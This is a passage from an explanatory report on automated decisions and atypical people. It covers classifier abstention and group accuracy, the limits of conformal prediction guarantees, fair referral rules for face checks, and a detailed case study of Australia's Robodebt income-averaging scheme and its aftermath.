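The top group gains 13 points and the middle group 8. The bottom group loses 8, because most of its cases lie on the wrong side of zero and its most confident answers are the most likely to be wrong. Jones and colleagues prove that for a bell curve, and for many other symmetrical curves, more abstention always raises accuracy when it is above 50% and always lowers it when it is below. Some real groups had lopsided curves, and their accuracy rose and then fell as abstention increased.

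Abstention can therefore harm a group most when the system has learned a shortcut that gives wrong answers for that group. In one of the five datasets, the classifier had to find fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. As with collapsed lungs, it did worst on ill patients without a chest tube or other device, and its confident errors on them would never reach a doctor for review.

Jones and colleagues also compared each classifier with a hypothetical one that gives the same number of right answers and the same number of wrong answers, but abstains without regard to group. The real classifiers did worse than the hypothetical ones on the worst group. Matching the hypothetical classifier is harder when the accuracy gap between groups before abstention is larger.

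One tested remedy is to close the accuracy gap between groups before letting the classifier abstain. Classifiers trained with group DRO, which minimises loss on the worst-off group, started with similar accuracy across groups, and abstention then improved the worst group's accuracy on every dataset tested. Group DRO requires group labels in training, which a face-check company may not have for people with facial paralysis.

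The study measured accuracy only on the answers given and left the harm of being refused to future work. In the invented example, the system refuses 67% of the middle group and 53% of the top group. For someone like Reddy, that difference could matter more than the accuracy of the answers the system gives.

### What a conformal guarantee promises

Some methods attach a guarantee to a system's answers. *Conformal prediction* replaces a single answer with a range, or a set of possible answers, that contains the truth with a chosen probability. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, use the example of a doctor who tells patients how much a drug will lower their blood pressure. A common version works like this:

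1. Fit any model to one part of the data.
2. Use the model to predict the outcomes of, say, 99 other patients, and record the size of each error.
3. For 90% coverage, take the 90th smallest of the 99 errors and call it q.
4. Give each new patient the range from the prediction minus q to the prediction plus q.

If the new patient comes from the same population, their error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 errors, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than q. This guarantee holds even if the model is poor, although the ranges will then be wide. In a yes-or-no face check, the set might contain "same person", "different person" or both, and the system would refer anyone whose set contained both.

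The 90% guarantee is an average over everyone. A method whose ranges contain the true value for 92% of the most typical 95% of people and for 52% of the other 5% meets it exactly, since 0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 52% = 90%. Barber and colleagues point out that a 95% guarantee would allow a doctor's ranges to be wrong for every patient under 25, provided they were right often enough for older patients.

A patient would prefer a guarantee for people exactly like them. Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no useful method can offer this without assumptions about the population. When people vary continuously, the data almost never include anyone with exactly the new patient's features, so the outcome for that combination could be anything. A method that guarantees coverage for every individual must therefore give ranges of infinite average length. The equivalent in a face check is to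 answer "could be either" for most people and send them to the fallback.

Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee would work, such as 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. A crude way to achieve this is to miss only 0.5% of all patients. Even if every miss falls in one group of 10%, the method misses at most 5% of that group. But ranges with 99.5% coverage can be very wide, and the researchers prove that no method does essentially better. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) still treats these limits as fundamental.

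Designers can do better if they name the groups in advance, or protect only groups of similar people. Barber and colleagues give a method for this, though the ranges widen as the collection of protected groups becomes more complex. For instance, a company that had tested enough people with facial paralysis could promise a certain error rate for them, but it could not promise the same for every possible face.

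### When refusing is fair

Some errors are unavoidable, so a company has to decide which ones to risk. A refusal can be better than a wrong match, which might let a thief into someone's bank account. Wrong matches can also hurt the person the system picks out. TechRadar's *‘Shaking from head to toe’* describes British shoppers whom staff accused of theft after facial recognition systems flagged them. Those systems search a list of suspects, while an identity check compares one person with one document. In both cases, the victim of a wrong match may have trouble proving what happened.

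A simple rule is to refer a case to a person when

chance of a wrong answer × cost of a wrong answer > cost of a referral.

If a wrong answer does 100 times as much harm as a referral, the system should refer anyone for whom its estimated chance of being right is below 99%. This is reasonable if a referral means two minutes with a border officer. If it means losing a job offer, a referral may do a fifth as much harm as a wrong answer, and the threshold should be 80%. The better the alternative, the more readily the system should refer people. Companies may get this wrong because they bear much of the losses from fraud, while users bear most of the harm from delay.

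Three conditions would make referrals much less costly for the people who need them:

- *An equal alternative.* The other route should lead to the same service with about the same effort. It should also be as secure, or impostors will claim to have facial paralysis in order to use it. An officer beside the e-gates partly meets this condition, although one respondent to Face Equality International's survey dreads the officers' comments about her or his face.
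- *Staff with authority to decide.* The company that answered Reddy could only send her back to the same selfie. A person who can look at her passport, speak to her on a video call and approve the check would have ended the loop.
- *A time limit.* A referral without a deadline can amount to a rejection. There must also be enough staff to meet the deadline, which Waymo lacked during the San Francisco blackout.

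Even a formal fallback may be unavailable in practice. Biometric Update's *HID makes the case for airport biometrics built for real-world conditions* describes a traveller in Indonesia whom passport gates refused five times because of the face of David Bowie on his T-shirt. The screen told him to consult an official, but there was none.

Existing law covers some of these conditions. The UK's Equality Act 2010 requires employers and service providers to make reasonable adjustments when their usual procedure puts a disabled person at a substantial disadvantage. A long-term severe disfigurement can count as a disability under the Act even if it doesn't limit what the person can do. In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act requires reasonable accommodations from most employers and reasonable changes to policies from businesses that serve the public, with exceptions for undue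 hardship and for changes that would fundamentally alter a service.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. If a company bases such a decision on a contract or on explicit consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. UK data protection law has similar safeguards. But under the EU regulation, a company normally has a month to respond to such a request, and two more if the matter is complex, by which time an employer may have hired someone else.

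## Robodebt: average income applied to irregular earners

Robodebt, an Australian government scheme, sent bills to people whose earnings didn't fit a simple formula, and many of those bills were for money they did not owe. From 2015 to 2019, the Department of Human Services compared benefit recipients' declared income with tax records to find overpayments. If someone didn't explain a difference, the department calculated a debt as though that person had earned the same amount every fortnight.

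The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, heard 115 witnesses and received over 958,000 documents from the government, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The overview of its final report, reproduced by the law blog barnoldlaw in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), describes Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

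### How averaging created debts

By law, a person's benefit depended on what they actually earned in each fortnight, so that someone with little or no income would get help at the time. The tax records came from employers, who reported a total for each worker and could give the whole financial year as the period of employment. The department divided the total evenly among the fortnights in that period, often all 26 in the year. If someone's benefit had been higher than the averaged income would allow, the department treated the difference as a debt and could add a 10% penalty.

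As a simplified example, suppose a benefit pays 600 Australian dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above 100. For incomes between 100 and 1,300 dollars,

benefit = 600 − 0.5 × (income − 100).

A person earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims no benefits. The job then ends, and for the next 13 fortnights the person earns nothing and correctly receives 600. Averaging turns this into a debt as follows:

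1. The employer reports 13 × 2,000 = 26,000 dollars for the year.
2. Spread over 26 fortnights, this is 1,000 a fortnight.
3. The benefit for someone who earns 1,000 is 600 − 0.5 × 900 = 150.
4. The person received 600 in each of 13 fortnights, so the supposed overpayment is 13 × 450 = 5,850 dollars.

The penalty would add another 585. The table compares this person with two others who also earned 26,000 dollars in the year.

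| Person | Earnings per fortnight | Benefit received | True debt | Debt from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady earner, reports correctly | 1,000 all year | 150 for 26 fortnights | 0 | 0 |
| Half-year worker, reports correctly | 2,000 for 13, then 0 for 13 | 600 for 13 fortnights | 0 | 5,850 |
| Steady earner, hides the earnings | 1,000 all year | 600 for 13 fortnights | 5,850 | 5,850 |

Averaging gives the right answer for both steady earners. But the half-year worker and the person who hid earnings have identical records: the same annual income, the same benefit payments and no declared earnings. No calculation based on these records alone can distinguish them. For the same reason, no learning method can succeed in both of the worlds in Zhao's proof. Payslips or exact dates from the employer would show which person was which.

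Deanna Amato, who later challenged her debt in court, had a history much like the half-year worker's. She worked full-time for the first six months of a financial year, then stopped to study and claimed Austudy, a student benefit. Austaxpolicy quotes her telling the Commission that the department had averaged her income over the whole year.

Averaging can give the right total even when income is irregular. Suppose someone receives benefits all year and alternates between earning 800 and 1,200 dollars a fortnight. The correct benefits are 250 and 50 dollars, which average 150, the same as for a steady income of 1,000. The total for the year is therefore right, provided the department offsets the fortnights against each other. The large error in the simplified example arises because averaging moves wages from a period without benefits into a period with them.

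### Steady earners were the exception

Peter Whiteford, in *Report to the Robodebt Royal Commission*, analysed government data on people who received the main working-age and student benefits between 2010 and 2019. The findings are his, not the Commission's. Among recipients with some income, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments had stable income over a financial year, compared with about 5% of those on Newstart (the main unemployment benefit) and Austudy, and 5% to 10% of those on parenting payments.

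Over 90% of people with variable income had periods when their income differed from their average by more than 100 dollars a fortnight, and over 80% had periods when it differed by more than 200. In the simplified example, an error of 200 dollars in someone's income can change a fortnight's benefit by 100. Many people also moved on and off benefits during a year. About 783,000 people were receiving Newstart at the start of 2015–16, and another 500,000 joined and 325,000 left during the year.

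Irregular earners were the great majority of benefit recipients with earnings, though they may be unusual among all workers. Their incomes had already varied in this way for years before the scheme began. The designers chose a rule that suited people with steady jobs and applied it to people who mostly didn't have them. If the department had checked the payslips of 100 randomly chosen Newstart recipients with earnings, it could have expected about 95 to have uneven incomes. In other cases, such as the woman who pushes her wheelchair backwards, the system failed an atypical person whom a random test could easily miss.

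### Savings and the burden of proof

For years before Robodebt, the department compared tax and benefit records and treated a discrepancy as a reason to investigate. Staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. An officer checked each file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required the employer to supply more precise pay information. The department decided whether to raise a debt only after these checks.

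This work was expensive. In its 2015 budget, the government announced a package of measures that it expected to save 1.7 billion dollars over five years, mostly through the scheme that became Robodebt. The department planned to review 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. To do this cheaply, it moved most of the process online and cut staff involvement as far as it could. From September 2016 it sent out 20,000 notices a week. Its staff had previously reviewed that many files in a year.

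The department also moved the burden of proof to recipients, who had to show that the tax figure was misleading, sometimes for work done five years earlier. The department's own website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and others were unhelpful.

Even people with good evidence could have trouble using it. The department left its compliance division's phone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online, and it told staff to direct callers back to the website. Debt notices didn't explain how the department had calculated the amount. Many letters went to old addresses or to online accounts that former recipients no longer checked.

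In trials in 2015, only about 40% of people who were sent letters contacted the department. If a thousand people who owed nothing received letters and responded at that rate, 600 would get a false debt even if everyone who replied could prove their case. Replying could also lead to a debt. Some people confirmed the annual figure because it was correct, with no warning that the department would then average it. By January 27, 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

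The Commission accepted that some recipients might have owed something, but nobody knows how many. Reporting income accurately could be difficult because pay periods didn't always match the benefit fortnight. barnoldlaw (2022) reproduces a Senate committee's account of a shift worker whose work pattern made accurate reporting impossible.

In effect, the department had optimised the cost of raising debts without counting the cost of false ones. A false debt that someone paid looked like a saving, and it was up to the recipient to find the error. The scheme also lost the government money. AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down* gives the final report's estimates as 4.7 billion dollars in planned savings, 406 million in actual savings and 971 million in costs. The responsible minister read the net loss, about 565 million, from the report at a press conference (the Department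 of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*).

### A fixed rule, not machine learning

Robodebt followed preset rules rather than learning from data. The Commission described the automation as a "system of business rules" that could not go beyond its specified actions, as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* quotes the description at greater length, including that the system was "extremely rigid" and that its rules would stay in place until a person changed them.

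So a system can fail on inputs outside its expected distribution even if it doesn't use machine learning. The arithmetic in the simplified example is correct, but the designers wrongly assumed that an annual total shows what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The real system also had ordinary software faults. It sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and it counted some earnings twice because employers' names didn't match. Fixing these faults would not have made averaging reliable.

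Automation made it possible to repeat the error on a far larger scale, but did not cause it. In 2015 the department ran a manual version of the scheme, in which staff also relied on the tax data to raise a debt if the recipient didn't reply.

Replacing the rule with a machine learning model given the same records would not have solved the problem. The model might have estimated who was most likely to owe money, which could have helped staff decide whom to investigate first, but it could not have established what a particular person earned in a particular fortnight. Even a simple fixed rule would have been enough with payslips for every fortnight.

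### The government's reasons and the Commission's answer

The government presented the scheme as a defence of public money. In January 2015 Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". As news reports of false debts multiplied in December 2016 and January 2017, ministers maintained that they were recovering taxpayers' money from people who were not entitled to it. The Commission said that a discrepancy did not necessarily mean an overpayment, and that earlier reviews of the most suspicious files had probably already found most of the money owed for those years.

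Ministers also insisted that the system had not changed. The department had used averaging before, but only in limited circumstances and often after the recipient had agreed that the average matched their real income. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, still describes averaging as a longstanding practice. That claim is compatible with the Commission's main objection, which was that the system used averages automatically whenever the recipient did not supply other evidence.

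In 2017, a government lawyer offered a more specific defence in a written opinion: the department could rely on averages "as a last resort" if a recipient had not provided information when given the chance. The Commission noted that the opinion cited no legislation or court decision. A missing reply is also poor evidence of what someone earned, particularly if the letter went to an old address.

In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information. The report was the government's best support, and ministers cited it against their critics for years. But the department had contributed heavily to the report, and a later investigation found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the inquiry.

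### How the scheme ended

Officials knew of the legal problem before the scheme began. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might conflict with the law's requirement to use actual fortnightly income. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 said that the scheme would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards did not mention averaging and said that no new legislation was needed.

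After the scheme began, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal cancelled some debts because averages alone could not prove them. The Department of Human Services corrected those cases but kept using the method. The tribunal didn't publish such decisions, so other recipients could not easily learn of them. In August 2018 a law firm sent the government draft advice that averaging was not permissible, and officials never had it finalised.

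Two recipients, Madeleine Masterton and Amato, took their cases to the Federal Court in 2019. The department recalculated Masterton's debt as zero, hoping to end her case before the court ruled on averaging. In September, the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence of a consistent income. On November 19, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged tax data. It then settled with Amato and agreed to a court declaration that averaged income could not establish that she owed a debt.

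In 2020, the government promised to refund or cancel all debts based wholly or partly on averaging. It refunded 746 million dollars to about 381,000 people, an average of almost 2,000 dollars each, and the Commission put the total written off at 1.751 billion dollars. *Accountability and justice*, a Senate committee report, gives an estimate of about 433,000 people affected, while the *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims.

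### Harm and compensation

Some people first learned of their supposed debts from debt collectors. The department could deduct money from a person's benefits or take their tax refund. Some people paid money they didn't owe because they couldn't prove their case or couldn't face trying. Others disproved the debts only after a long and stressful search for records.

According to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), some people went without food and some took their own lives. Rhys Cauzzo and Jarrad Madgwick died by suicide after receiving Robodebt notices. Their mothers, Jenny Miller and Kath Madgwick, took part in the legal proceedings, and the judge who approved the latest settlement thanked them for their fortitude.

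In June 2021, the Federal Court approved a first settlement of the class action, for $112 million. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes this sum as interest for certain group members, including legal costs. The Royal Commission later uncovered evidence that officials had tried to mislead investigations. The claimants' lawyers appealed in 2024, and the government agreed to pay another $475 million, which the court approved on June 23, 2026.

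About 125,000 people had registered for the new settlement, so the average payment would be about 3,800 dollars. Claimants can choose a fixed payment or an individual assessment. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that the lawyers expected to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and to start paying individually assessed claims in mid-2028. Some claimants will therefore be paid more than ten years after their first notice.

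### Integrity findings and legal changes

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported in March 2026. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials preparing the Cabinet submission in 2015, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The investigators referred neither for prosecution, because key admissions in the inquiry were inadmissible in criminal proceedings and the remaining evidence was insufficient. They found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Morrison.

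Averaging would have been unreliable even if every official had been honest, but these two deceptions weakened checks that might have stopped it. Several of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations therefore concern such checks. It recommended that any new budget proposal state whether it needs a change in the law and include the relevant legal advice, and that officials have a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman. The anti-corruption investigators reported that the government had since carried out the recommendations on the budget process and on agencies' dealings with the Ombudsman.

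Progress on automated decisions is less clear. The Royal Commission asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation, with a clear way to seek review, plain explanations, and published rules that independent experts could examine. It also suggested a body to audit automated systems for fairness and usability. Publishing the averaging rule would have let outsiders find the flaw by working through a single case. Whiteford had warned about the method as early as 2017.

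The government responded that it would consider such a framework, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. When the corruption findings came out more than two years later, *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), a statement by independent MP Kate Chaney, still called for stronger regulation of automated decisions in government.
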